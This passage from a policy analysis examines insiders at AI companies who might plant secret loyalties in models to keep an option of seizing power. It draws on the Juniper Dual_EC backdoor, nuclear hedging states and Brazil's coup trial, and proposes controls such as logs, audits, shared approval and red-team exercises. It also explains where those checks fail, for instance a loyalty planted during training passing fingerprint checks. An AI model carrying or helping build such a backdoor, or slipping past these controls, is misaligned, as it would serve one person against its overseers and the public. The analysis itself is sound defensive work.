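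What happened next is less encouraging for someone who wants to keep a hidden option. The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own value of Q. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different value. Whoever had chosen the new value could then decrypt traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper did not announce that it had found the change until December 2015.

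The intruder had to change very little, because the design already allowed someone to hold a secret key and the intruder only had to take that person's place. A secretly loyal model could have a similar flaw. It must have some way of recognising its principal or the principal's interests, and a person who discovered it might imitate the principal or, with access to the weights, substitute someone else. A loyalty produced by training also lacks the mathematical guarantee of Dual_EC, which outsiders could not exploit without altering the software because they could not calculate d.

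An insider who plants a loyalty therefore risks a rival taking it over. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival uses it to seize power, and the insider would find that as bad as a failed coup of their own, the expected loss is another 2, more than half of the 3.7 that preparing was worth. The insider might not find out for years, as Juniper didn't, and asking the company's security team to check would risk exposing the plan.

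## States that stay close to a nuclear weapon without building one

No insider at an AI company is known to have kept open the option of seizing power, so there is no record of the effort and risk involved. There is a long record of governments doing something similar with nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, dozens of governments have acquired the means to make material for a bomb, usually with a civilian explanation, and most have never built one. Other governments had to guess what they intended, and a few responded by attacking.

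### Hedging and latency

In the 1960s many experts predicted that dozens of states would soon have nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite (2002) asked why this hadn't happened. Some governments had given up on acquiring nuclear weapons, but others had turned to what Levite called nuclear hedging. A state hedges when it maintains, or appears to maintain, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons using its own technical capacity within a period ranging from several weeks to a few years.

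Later researchers have mostly studied nuclear latency, which is the capacity to build a nuclear weapon, whatever the state's intentions. They usually count a state as latent if it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes serve the nuclear power industry and can also supply material for a weapon. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, says that obtaining this material is by far the hardest part of making a bomb. A latent state may have no interest in weapons, just as most people with privileged access to an AI model have no interest in a coup.

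*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) is the main source of data. It lists every known enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012, in 253 entries. Fuhrmann later counted 33 countries that have had such plants at some time, but only nine have nuclear weapons today.

### Sweden's freedom of action

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the mid-1950s its supreme commander was publicly arguing for them. The country also planned civilian reactors fueled by its own natural uranium, which would have made it independent of imported fuel and could have produced plutonium for the armed forces.

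The governing Social Democrats were divided, and around 1960 they settled on a compromise they called freedom of action. Sweden would not develop a weapon, but its defence scientists could study how to protect the country against one. Sweden, a neutral state close to the Soviet Union, sincerely wanted that protection, and the research also taught its scientists a good deal about how to build a bomb.

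The option became less attractive during the 1960s. Sweden's air force and navy saw that a bomb would compete with aircraft and ships for money. The United States, which knew roughly what Sweden was doing, offered cheap enriched fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, a little over two decades after the research began. In 1970 it abandoned a large reactor at Marviken, built to the original design, before loading any fuel.

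Sweden's nuclear option cost it mainly money, much of it spent on a type of reactor it might have wanted anyway. No country imposed sanctions or threatened to attack. In 1985 a Swedish technical magazine reported that the weapons research had gone further than the public knew, but Sweden had given up the option years earlier, and the report caused little more than embarrassment. An insider who had once planted a secret loyalty in an AI model could not expect to be treated as leniently.

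Levite attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to a political climate that the United States created. That fits Sweden, which gave up pursuing the bomb after the alternatives improved. The sceptic's argument about lab leaders follows the same logic.

### Japan's option under inspection

Japan has had the capacity to separate plutonium since the 1970s. Its governments say they will never build nuclear weapons, and its large nuclear power industry gives them a credible reason for having the technology. But an internal Foreign Ministry paper from 1969 recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons without acquiring them for the time being. Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers who thought this potential had a deterrent effect, and an unnamed defence official who expected Japan to start building weapons if a North Korean missile hit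 Japanese soil.

Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check the plutonium held in Japan. The United States has consented to Japan reprocessing spent fuel, which separates the plutonium, but has refused this consent to some other allies. China often criticises the stockpile, but no country has imposed sanctions over it or bombed a Japanese plant.

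The cost of the option is hard to estimate. Work on Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993, and its operator has postponed completion more than two dozen times. The plant has an estimated lifetime cost of around 15 trillion yen (about $100 billion), but nobody can say how much of that Japan would have spent if the technology had no military use.

Inspection also makes the option harder to use by surprise. If Japan diverted plutonium to a weapon, inspectors would probably notice, and other governments would have time to respond. Japan can accept this because its ability to build a weapon is useful only if others know about it. A would-be usurper who told the board about their access, and let it log everything, would also arouse little suspicion, but the access would lose most of its usefulness.

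### Iran's option and its price

Iran kept an enrichment plant at Natanz secret until August 2002, when Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group revealed it, according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. Such a plant can make reactor fuel, but hiding it made it look suspicious, and Iran has struggled ever since to convince other governments that its aims are peaceful.

Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 and announced in 2006 that it would resume. That year the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. A 2015 deal lifted the sanctions in return for limits on the programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), for at least ten years the limits would have kept Iran a year or more away from having enough material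 for one weapon, as long as it used only its declared plants. For a while Iran had an option somewhat like Japan's, though other states trusted it less and it would have needed longer to build a weapon.

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Saboteurs, probably Israeli, later attacked Natanz at least twice. Five days after the second attack, in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The deal had allowed 3.67 per cent, which is enough for a power station, and weapons need about 90 per cent. In 2022 an adviser to the supreme leader plainly described hedging when he said that Iran was technically capable of making a bomb but had not decided whether to make one.

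By June 2025 Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (Piotrowski, 2026) estimates that this would have been enough for eight or nine weapons within a few months of a decision to build them. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had decided not to restart its weapons programme. But the head of the IAEA told its board in June that he could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful unless Iran cooperated more (UN News, 2025).

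On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing nine days later. Iran counted 1,060 dead after twelve days of war, and the Security Council's earlier sanctions returned in September.

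A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, eleven days after indirect talks between Iran and the United States. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) notes that Israel and the United States said they wanted regime change as well as to hit the nuclear and missile programmes, so Iran's nuclear option can't fully explain the war. The war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April led to a draft memorandum in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. Fighting resumed in July.

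In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council again, by 23 votes to 3. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association thought the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the move and both have a veto. By November the US and Iran were negotiating quietly, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

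Even so, the attacks have not destroyed Iran's option to build a weapon. The 2025 strikes wrecked or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. *US intelligence* (Aaj News) reports that about two months into the 2026 war, American assessments were that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, the same estimate as after the 2025 strikes.

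The attacks left outsiders able to see much less of Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Iran now says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), though the Western powers reply that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Preventive action may therefore have given Iran a stronger motive to build a weapon and a better chance of doing so unobserved.

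### Does latency bring influence or attack?

Three countries are too few to establish what usually happens, and these three differ in many ways besides their nuclear programmes. Sweden and Japan, for instance, had good relations with Washington. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across all the latent states.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Applying this finding to Iran under the 2015 deal, they expected its latency to do its economy and security more harm than good. Later events fit that prediction, but the deal's collapse means they are not a clean test of it.

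Fuhrmann is more optimistic about what latency can do. His chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways an unarmed state might deter an enemy. It can threaten to build weapons if provoked, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977. It can also threaten to build and use them, or leave its enemy unsure whether it already has any. All three are risky because an enemy who expects the state to build a bomb has a reason to strike first. The state must therefore persuade others that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone.

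To test this, Fuhrmann examined pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations. He matched and weighted the pairs to make them comparable, then compared the change in agreement after one rival became latent with the change over the same years in pairs where neither did, a method called difference-in-differences. If agreement rose by five points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect would be three points.

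The results depended on the latent state's aim. When its programme was restrained, its foreign policy preferences and its rival's became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, an effect that lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a weapon, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Fuhrmann also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and that those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. States racing for a weapon deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

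The two studies disagree about whether latency deters anyone. This may be partly because an average over all latent states mixes Japan with countries that were racing for a bomb, so benefits to some cancel harm to others. Fuhrmann separates restrained programmes from racing ones, but with decades of hindsight, whereas rivals had to guess at the time. UN votes are also a rather indirect measure of security, since two governments can vote alike and still prepare for war.

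*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) argues that nuclear latency creates uncertainty about a state's intentions, and studies how that uncertainty affects American offers of cooperation. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) finds that states bargaining with Washington do best with a moderate amount of latency. A state with too little has nothing to trade, and one that is nearly armed may find it hard to convince anyone that it will stop.

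Iran in 2025 is hard to fit into any such classification. If American intelligence was right, it was hedging and had not decided to build a weapon, but this restraint did not protect it from attack.

### When a cheap option becomes expensive

A rival does not need to believe that a state will probably build a bomb before an attack seems worthwhile. Let b be the chance, in the rival's view, that the state will build one, and H the harm this would do to the rival. An attack costs the rival K and has a chance e of preventing the bomb. Attacking looks better than doing nothing if

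b × e × H > K, or b > K / (eH).

With invented figures of H = 1,000, K = 50 and e = 0.5, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the rival leaves the hedging state alone at 9 per cent but attacks at 11 per cent. If the rival finds an easier way to attack, so that K falls to 25, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and a state at 9 per cent is in danger even though it has changed nothing. Israeli strikes in 2024 weakened Iran's air defences, which probably lowered the threshold in this way.

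Real governments can also use sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy, so the consequences for a state increase in steps. Iran has faced most of these measures over more than twenty years. The consequences in one year did not reliably predict those in the next, because they depended on what other governments feared and what they could do about it.

The same applies to an insider who keeps adding to their preparations. In the base example of the option calculation, preparing was worth 3.7, with an 80 per cent chance of success in a favourable opening and a 5 per cent chance of exposure. If one more step raised the chance of success to 90 per cent without changing the chance of exposure, the value would rise to 5.6. But if the step had no good innocent explanation and raised the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the value would fall to −1.6. The step is worth taking only if the chance of exposure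 stays below about 9 per cent.

Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which brought it much closer to a weapon. The step was revealing because very few purely civilian power programmes would take it.

Piotrowski thinks the 2026 war seems to show that Iran was foolish to stay close to a weapon without building one. Some Iranians might draw the opposite lesson, that Iran should have gone ahead and built one, and point to North Korea, which built its bombs and has not been attacked since. An insider planning to seize power may face a similar choice between abandoning the plan and speeding it up once colleagues become suspicious. Abandoning it is attractive only if it brings some safety, so threats work best with a credible promise not to harm those who stop. Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe that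 stopping will save them.

### Where an insider differs from a state

Hedging states gain when other governments know they are close to a weapon. North Korean officials once showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen North Korea's deterrent. A hedging state can win concessions for decades without building a weapon, and these help offset the expense of keeping the option. An insider who has secretly made an AI model loyal to them can't reveal this to the board to get a better contract. Almost all of the secret loyalty's value comes from the chance of using it, so an insider should be willing to give up less to keep it than a state would to keep its nuclear option.

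The NPT allows states to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, requires those without weapons to declare their nuclear material and accept inspections, and lets members withdraw at three months' notice. A state can therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the law, and inspectors can check its activities against its declaration. No treaty defines how much access to a helpful-only model is normal for the head of an AI company. This makes an insider's early steps harder to detect, but leaves an honest executive with no accepted way to prove that their access is harmless.

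No authority can arrest a state, and stopping one by force means war, which would do the attacker so much harm that many hedging states have been left alone for decades. A company that suspects a researcher of plotting to seize power can suspend them in an afternoon. Suppose a seizure of power would do the same 1,000 units of harm, and dismissing a suspect does the company 5 units of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of ending the plot. Dismissal then looks worthwhile if the chance that the suspect is plotting exceeds about 0.6 per cent. A company that followed this rule would dismiss many innocent people, so it would need milder measures, such as withdrawing a permission. These are also easy for a company to take, whereas a government would find it harder to take away another country's scientists and uranium.

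The penalty also falls on different people. Ordinary Iranians suffered most from sanctions and war, while the officials who chose the policy stayed in power for more than twenty years, although Khamenei eventually lost his life. An insider who loses a job or goes to prison is punished personally, and much sooner. The difference is smallest for a chief executive who controls the board, because they are hard to dismiss and trying to do so may put the whole company at risk.

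## Brazil's failed coup plot and the punishment of preparation

Unlike states that keep open the option of building nuclear weapons, people who plot against their own government can spend decades in prison. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, is serving 27 years and 3 months for a coup plot that never produced a signed order. AI played no part in the plot, but the trial examined how far a group's preparations went, how investigators found them, and whether the law punishes people who stop before the last step.

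### A decree that nobody signed

Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Supreme Court later found that an adviser brought him a draft decree on 6 December that provided for a new election and the arrest of several officials, including Supreme Court justices and the president of the Senate. The court found that Bolsonaro had the list cut to one justice, Alexandre de Moraes, who also headed the electoral court.

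The decree would have been useless without soldiers to enforce it. Bolsonaro presented the plan to senior officers on 7 December, and a week later his defence minister called in the commanders of the three services to see a new version. The Air Force commander, Carlos Baptista Júnior, understood that the decree would keep the elected government out of office. He left before the meeting ended, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*. The Army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, also refused. The Navy commander, Almir Garnier, agreed to take part and offered his troops, according to a summary of the case in Correio Braziliense (2025).

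The group then tried to change the commanders' minds. The prosecutor general's office, or PGR, told the court that the plotters organised online attacks on the two who had refused and encouraged protest camps outside barracks, hoping that disorder would draw the Army in. Some of them also planned to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes. They followed Moraes, moved people and weapons to the capital, and stopped only because the decree never came. The general who wrote the assassination plan called it an exercise of imagination. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

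Bolsonaro admits he met the officers but says he discussed only constitutional measures. His lawyers argued that the version of the decree that ordered arrests is not in the case file, and that only one witness claims to have seen it.

The commanders testified that Bolsonaro would sign the measures as soon as the armed forces agreed. To that extent the plot resembled an option, since the plotters had prepared and were waiting for favourable conditions. But they could only find out whether conditions were favourable by asking the people whose help they needed, and anyone who refused became a potential witness.

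### How investigators found it

The commanders who refused did not make the approach public. Their statements to the police came out only in March 2024, as Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024) reported. Other evidence had surfaced earlier, some of it by luck. After the riot, police searched the home of Anderson Torres, a former justice minister, and found a draft decree. In May 2023 they arrested Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, Mauro Cid, in an inquiry into falsified vaccination records, and found another draft on his phone.

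Cid agreed to testify in return for a lighter sentence. The defence called him a habitual liar, but the judges unanimously rejected a challenge to his plea agreement. The PGR said the police had found the strongest evidence themselves and Cid had mostly confirmed it afterwards. The plotters had documented nearly every stage in notes, spreadsheets, recordings and messages, and kept one plan in a folder called "important memories".

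Cid received two years under his deal, according to *STF define que Bolsonaro deve cumprir 27 anos de prisão* (2025), an article from Lula's party, the PT. Garnier and Torres, who made no such deal, received 24 years each. If only years in prison matter, a defendant facing 24 years should accept two whenever the chance of conviction is above one in twelve. Anyone who prepares a coup with others has to expect that some of them will make this calculation.

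Bolsonaro suffered little for his preparations while he was president. Prosecutors date the plot from mid-2021, and he kept his office and his command of the armed forces for another year and a half. In 2023 the electoral court imposed the first serious penalty, barring him from running for office for eight years because he had attacked the voting system in a televised meeting with ambassadors. His criminal trial came two years later. A chief executive who can influence a company's investigators might be similarly protected, but only while they keep the job.

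### The judgment and the fate of the sentences

On 11 September 2025 a panel of five Supreme Court justices convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one, along with seven allies. His sentence had five parts:

| Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Attempted coup d'état | 8 years 2 months |
| Leading an armed criminal organisation | 7 years 7 months |
| Attempted violent abolition of the democratic rule of law | 6 years 6 months |
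| Damage to public property | 2 years 6 months |
| Damage to protected heritage | 2 years 6 months |

The two coup offences date from a 2021 law that Bolsonaro signed, according to Global Voices' *For the first time in its history, Brazil sentences military officers* (2025). Both punish the attempt because, as the PGR explained, a legal order that has been overthrown by force can do nothing about the people who overthrew it.

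A further appeal would have required two votes for acquittal, and Bolsonaro had one. The convictions became final in November 2025 and the defendants went to prison. In December the court convicted another group, which it blamed for the draft decree and the assassination plan, among other things. Correio Braziliense listed sentences ranging from 21 years to 26 years and 6 months for four members of that group.

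Politicians were already trying to shorten these sentences. Congress passed a bill in December 2025 that changes how courts calculate punishment for crimes against democracy. Lula vetoed it in January, but Congress enacted it in May. Under the law, judges could reduce the sentences for lesser crimes instead of adding them all to the main one (Dominican Republic Post, *Brazil Supreme Court backs law that could slash Bolsonaro’s prison sentence*, 2026). The law also lets prisoners move to lighter custody sooner (Martins, *Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026).

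By 6 December 2026, six of the ten sitting justices had voted to uphold the law, though they could still change their votes until the 15th. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much less time Bolsonaro would serve. If a court counted only the longer of his two coup sentences, his total would fall to 20 years and 9 months. He is 71 and serving the sentence at home because of poor health. A plotter with powerful political friends can therefore hope for a lighter punishment than the one the judge announces, though Bolsonaro could hardly have relied on this in 2022.

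### When does preparation become an attempt?

Criminal law generally does not punish people for thinking about a crime, and often does not punish them for preparing one. Under English law, an act counts as a criminal attempt only if it is "more than merely preparatory". In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had gone into a school with a knife, rope and tape, apparently to kidnap a child, because he had not approached any pupil.

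The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, allows punishment at an earlier stage. It requires a substantial step towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose, which is close to requiring a high likelihood ratio. An executive who only kept privileged access to a model would escape punishment under either rule. Building a hidden loyalty into a model might count as a substantial step if prosecutors could prove its purpose.

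Both Brazilian coup offences require violence or a serious threat. Bolsonaro's lawyers argued that discussing an unsigned draft was at most preparation, which Brazilian law does not punish. Luiz Fux, the dissenting judge, agreed that any use of the armed forces would have needed a formal decree. His vote took some 13 hours to read, according to Michigan Public's *Brazil's ex-President Bolsonaro sentenced to 27 years for coup plot* (2025). He also objected that the defence had received about 70 terabytes of evidence with too little time to study it. IntelliNews' *Brazil’s Supreme Court jails Bolsonaro for 27 years over coup plot* reported that he saw the riot of 8 January as the work of a "disorderly mob" and not as part of an organised conspiracy.

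The majority held that drafting a decree to arrest officials of other branches of government was already part of carrying out the crime. The PGR put more weight on the meetings. It argued that when a president and a defence minister call in the commanders and urge them to join, they are not having a harmless conversation among people without the means to stage a coup. The case for treating the meetings as part of the crime is stronger than the case for the draft, because a president who asks his generals to enforce an illegal order is already trying to obtain the force he needs, while someone who writes the same order and does nothing with it has done much less.

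Until the plotters approached the commanders, much of what they did was deniable. The PGR conceded that the events leading to an attempted coup do not always look like crimes individually. It treated Bolsonaro's 2021 speeches against voting machines as part of the plot because of what came later. The defence replied that Congress had refused to make spreading election falsehoods a crime. An early step can therefore be lawful and easy to explain at the time and still become evidence years later.

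The disagreement also affects what the case shows about the penalty for preparing. If the majority was right, the 27-year sentence mostly reflects L, the loss from a failed attempt in the option calculation. If the defence was right, Brazil punished preparation about as severely as it would have punished a failed coup, and D, the penalty for exposure, is close to L. In the base example, raising D from 40 to 100 lowered the value of preparing to 0.7, less than the value of waiting unprepared.

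### What it costs to stop

The rules on withdrawal determine what punishment a plotter still faces after abandoning a plot. Under Brazil's penal code, a person who voluntarily stops before completing a crime is liable only for what they have already done. Bolsonaro's lawyers claimed this protection as a fallback, saying he had signed nothing, had discouraged his supporters from rash acts and could have gone further if he had wanted to. Fux pointed out that a president can replace commanders who refuse.

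The majority answered that these offences punish the attempt as a complete crime, so it is too late to withdraw once the attempt has begun. It is also doubtful that he stopped voluntarily. If he gave up because the Army would not follow him, he lacked the means to continue, and stopping for that reason usually brings no legal benefit.

The Model Penal Code accepts withdrawal as a defence to attempt, but only if it is complete and voluntary. Someone who stops because the risk of detection has risen does not qualify, nor does someone who is waiting for a better moment. An insider who keeps the option of seizing power open is waiting for a better moment, so they would have to give up the plan for good to use the defence, and might struggle to prove that they had.

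An insider who abandons a plan may still be exposed by the evidence left behind, and that risk can push them towards an attempt. If the chance of discovery after stopping is one in four and the penalty is 100, the insider would prefer to make an attempt whenever its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. Cutting the penalty to 10 for people who stop would raise this threshold to almost 49 per cent. Leniency towards them therefore makes people who have prepared less likely to go ahead.

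But leniency towards those who stop also makes it more attractive to start preparing. In the base example, conditions never turn favourable in nine futures out of ten, and the insider gives up. If investigators find the old evidence in a tenth of those cases, a penalty of 40 lowers the value of preparing from 3.7 to about 0.3, below the 1.0 from waiting unprepared. If the penalty for those who stopped is only 10, preparing is worth about 2.8 and is again the better choice.

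One way around this is to reward only people who help to stop the plot. German law punishes preparing a violent overthrow of the state with up to ten years in prison, but courts may reduce or waive the sentence for someone who voluntarily abandons the plan and averts any danger they know they have created of others continuing it. A lone insider who has already given up has less reason to come forward. If the chance of discovery is one in ten and the penalty is 40, the expected penalty for staying silent is 4, so the penalty for confessing has to be below 4.

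### Accomplices and the law of conspiracy

Conspiracy law can punish people before they attempt anything, because the agreement itself is the crime. One justification is that a group can do more harm than one person and is less likely to drop a plan, since its members hold one another to it. An agreement is also better evidence of intent than a private thought. In the United States, two or more people who agree to overthrow the government by force commit seditious conspiracy and face up to 20 years in prison, even if they never attempt it.

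Brazil has no general crime of conspiracy, but its law against criminal organisations serves a similar purpose. It applies to structured groups of at least four people who divide up tasks, and it accounts for 7 years and 7 months of Bolsonaro's sentence.

Leaving a conspiracy is harder than abandoning a plan of one's own. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the US Supreme Court explained that a member who withdraws is not liable for what the others do afterwards but remains guilty of the original conspiracy. Merely ceasing to take part does not count as withdrawal. The Model Penal Code offers a full defence only to a member who thwarts the plot. Both rules give a nervous accomplice a reason to go to the police.

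In the base example, the insider has a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Suppose that each accomplice independently adds a 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away:

| Accomplices | Chance of exposure | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | +3.7 |
| 3 | 11% | +1.1 |
| 5 | 14% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 22% | −4.3 |

With more than three accomplices, the insider would do better to wait unprepared, unless the accomplices also improve the odds of success. Real accomplices are also not independent, because once one starts talking, the others have more reason to seek their own deals.

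### If AI systems had replaced the officers

According to the PGR, the coup failed because the Army and Air Force commanders would not join it. Bolsonaro could have dismissed them, as Fux noted, but their successors and the officers below them might also have refused. AI systems loyal to one person could remove the risk of refusal at every rank at once. They would also let an insider plan without confiding in anyone, which corresponds to moving from the lower rows of the table above to the top row.

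Conspiracy law would then no longer be a threat, because it requires an agreement between people and the law does not treat an AI system as a person. An insider who planned a seizure of power with a model's help would legally be acting alone, and prosecutors would have to wait for an attempt. Even the seizure itself might not legally count as one, because the Brazilian and American coup offences both require force or the threat of it, and the chief executive in the 2025 scenario uses neither.

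The loss of human witnesses would matter less if records survived. The Brazilian case rested mainly on seized files, and Cid's testimony mainly supported them. Investigators also would not need a plea deal to get evidence from a model, since they could read its logs and test a stored copy. But the Brazilian plotters wrote so much down partly because many people had to coordinate, and one person using an unlogged model might leave far fewer records.

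Human refusal would still matter while machines are replacing soldiers. Somebody has to approve those machines, and until then a plotter needs people like Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior either to consent or to fail to notice. The two commanders blocked the plot but did not expose it, which shows the limits of this safeguard. If a company relied on its engineers to refuse improper requests but not to report them, it might never learn that anyone had made them.

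### Plots that leave no record

Brazil is only one case, and we know about it because the plot failed in public. If twenty groups prepared a coup and quietly gave up, and investigators later discovered two of them, the record would contain only two plots, both exposed, even though the true chance of exposure was one in ten. Successful plotters are also missing from the court records because they control the courts. Nobody knows how many officials or executives have taken a few early steps and then changed their minds.

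Plots that come to light probably also involve more people and more carelessness than those that stay hidden. Bolsonaro's circle filmed its meetings, saved its plans under memorable names and approached commanders who disagreed with it. It then lost control of the government to its intended victims, who had strong reason to support an investigation. An insider who worked alone, wrote little down and kept their job would be less likely to be exposed than these plotters were.

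This selection distorts the severity of the punishment less, because severity depends more on the law and the judges than on how careful the plotters were. The case is therefore better evidence about D than about h, the chance of exposure. It suggests that plotters who ask for armed support can expect to be punished almost as severely as if they had tried and failed. The punishment for those who stop at drafts and permissions is less certain, since even Brazil's judges disagreed about it.

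## Rules and audits that raise the cost of preparation

A court can punish a coup plot only after somebody has found it. Companies and governments can also make preparation less attractive before it begins, and researchers have proposed many ways to do so. It helps to sort these proposals by the part of the option formula they change. In the base example, preparing is worth 3.7 and waiting unprepared is worth 1.0. The table shows how far each kind of measure, acting alone, would have to go before waiting became the better choice:

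| Measure | What it changes | Base figure | Waiting becomes better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, audits, protected reporting | Chance of exposure, h | 5% | 11% |
| Heavier punishment | Penalty for exposure, D | 40 | 94 |
| Several comparable suppliers | Chance of success, s | 80% | 66% |

Expiring access and shared approval have no row because they work differently, by stopping the insider from completing the step at all.

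### Records the insider cannot erase

Many of the proposals would raise the chance of exposure. *AI Integrity* recommends logs that nobody can alter, kept on write-once storage. An executive could not then order an engineer to delete last month's entries, though the logs would not help if the executive's account was never logged. Forethought suggests that companies offer unrestricted models only through systems that record and monitor their use, or avoid training them. It also wants reviewers to look back over many sessions with each user's job in mind, because much of what a plotter might ask for resembles lawful work, such as lobbying, and looks suspicious only as a pattern.

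A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a model's weights just after training. Changing any weight changes the code, so if people in several places keep copies of it, an insider cannot swap in a different model unnoticed. But the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed code to check, and saving a record of every step would take a vast amount of storage. A loyalty planted during an ordinary training run would pass the fingerprint check. Finding it requires an audit, and Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the history of changes to that code as well as the model.

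Forethought also proposes that testers try to get hold of an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. This is one of the few ways to estimate h. If a company's controls caught the testers in eight exercises out of twenty, an insider would have to take a 40 per cent chance of exposure seriously. The estimate would be rough, because testers don't risk prison and may be bolder than a real plotter. Publishing it could still deter insiders, because their decisions depend on how likely they think exposure is.

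### Permission from a second person

Shared approval means nobody can use an unrestricted model, or change how a model is trained, without a colleague's consent. Forethought also proposes dividing the stages of development among different teams of people, even after AI systems can do all the work.

Suppose that an insider needs one colleague's approval, that the colleague agrees half the time, and that a refusal leaves the insider waiting unprepared. If the colleague never reports a request, asking is worth the average of 3.7 and 1.0, or about 2.4. That is still better than not asking. If w is the chance that the colleague refuses and also reports it, with a penalty of 40, asking is worth

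0.5 × 3.7 + (0.5 − w) × 1.0 − 40w = 2.35 − 41w.

This falls below 1.0 once w exceeds about 3.3 per cent, so a small chance of a report deters the insider more than an even chance of a silent refusal. However, the request itself may be easy to explain. If the insider loses only 10 by being reported, w has to exceed about 12 per cent for this to fall below 1.0.

Forethought suggests that developers could train AI systems to refuse to plant secret loyalties and configure them to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An unrestricted model would not have this training, so the alert would have to come from the systems around it.

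Time limits on access can backfire by giving an insider a reason to plant a secret loyalty in a model before their access expires. Companies should therefore restrict changes to training at least as early as they restrict the use of models.

All these controls slow down honest work. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but expects this to be harder if the controls impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. Removing them would also be a warning sign if honest leaders rarely did it.

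### Will staff report what they see?

Shared approval depends on employees who are willing to speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

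The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The dispute is not about a seizure of power.

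Outsiders and most employees cannot tell which account is right. An engineer who notices a strange request for access knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the request is part of a plot and a 20% chance of being fired for reporting it. Reporting is then worthwhile only if stopping a plot matters more than four times as much to them as keeping the job. If protection reduced the risk of dismissal to 2%, stopping a plot would have to matter only 0.4 times as much.

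Small changes in staff confidence could also change an insider's decision. In the shared-approval example, asking a colleague is worth about 0.3 to the insider if the chance of a report is 5 per cent, and about 1.5 if it is 2 per cent. Asking is better than waiting only at 2 per cent.

OpenAI's position is defensible in principle, because a company that guards dangerous models has to enforce confidentiality, and a dishonest insider could claim to be raising safety concerns. Clear written rules about whom employees may contact outside the company, and what they may share, would make it easier to distinguish a protected report from a leak.

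### Comparable models from several suppliers
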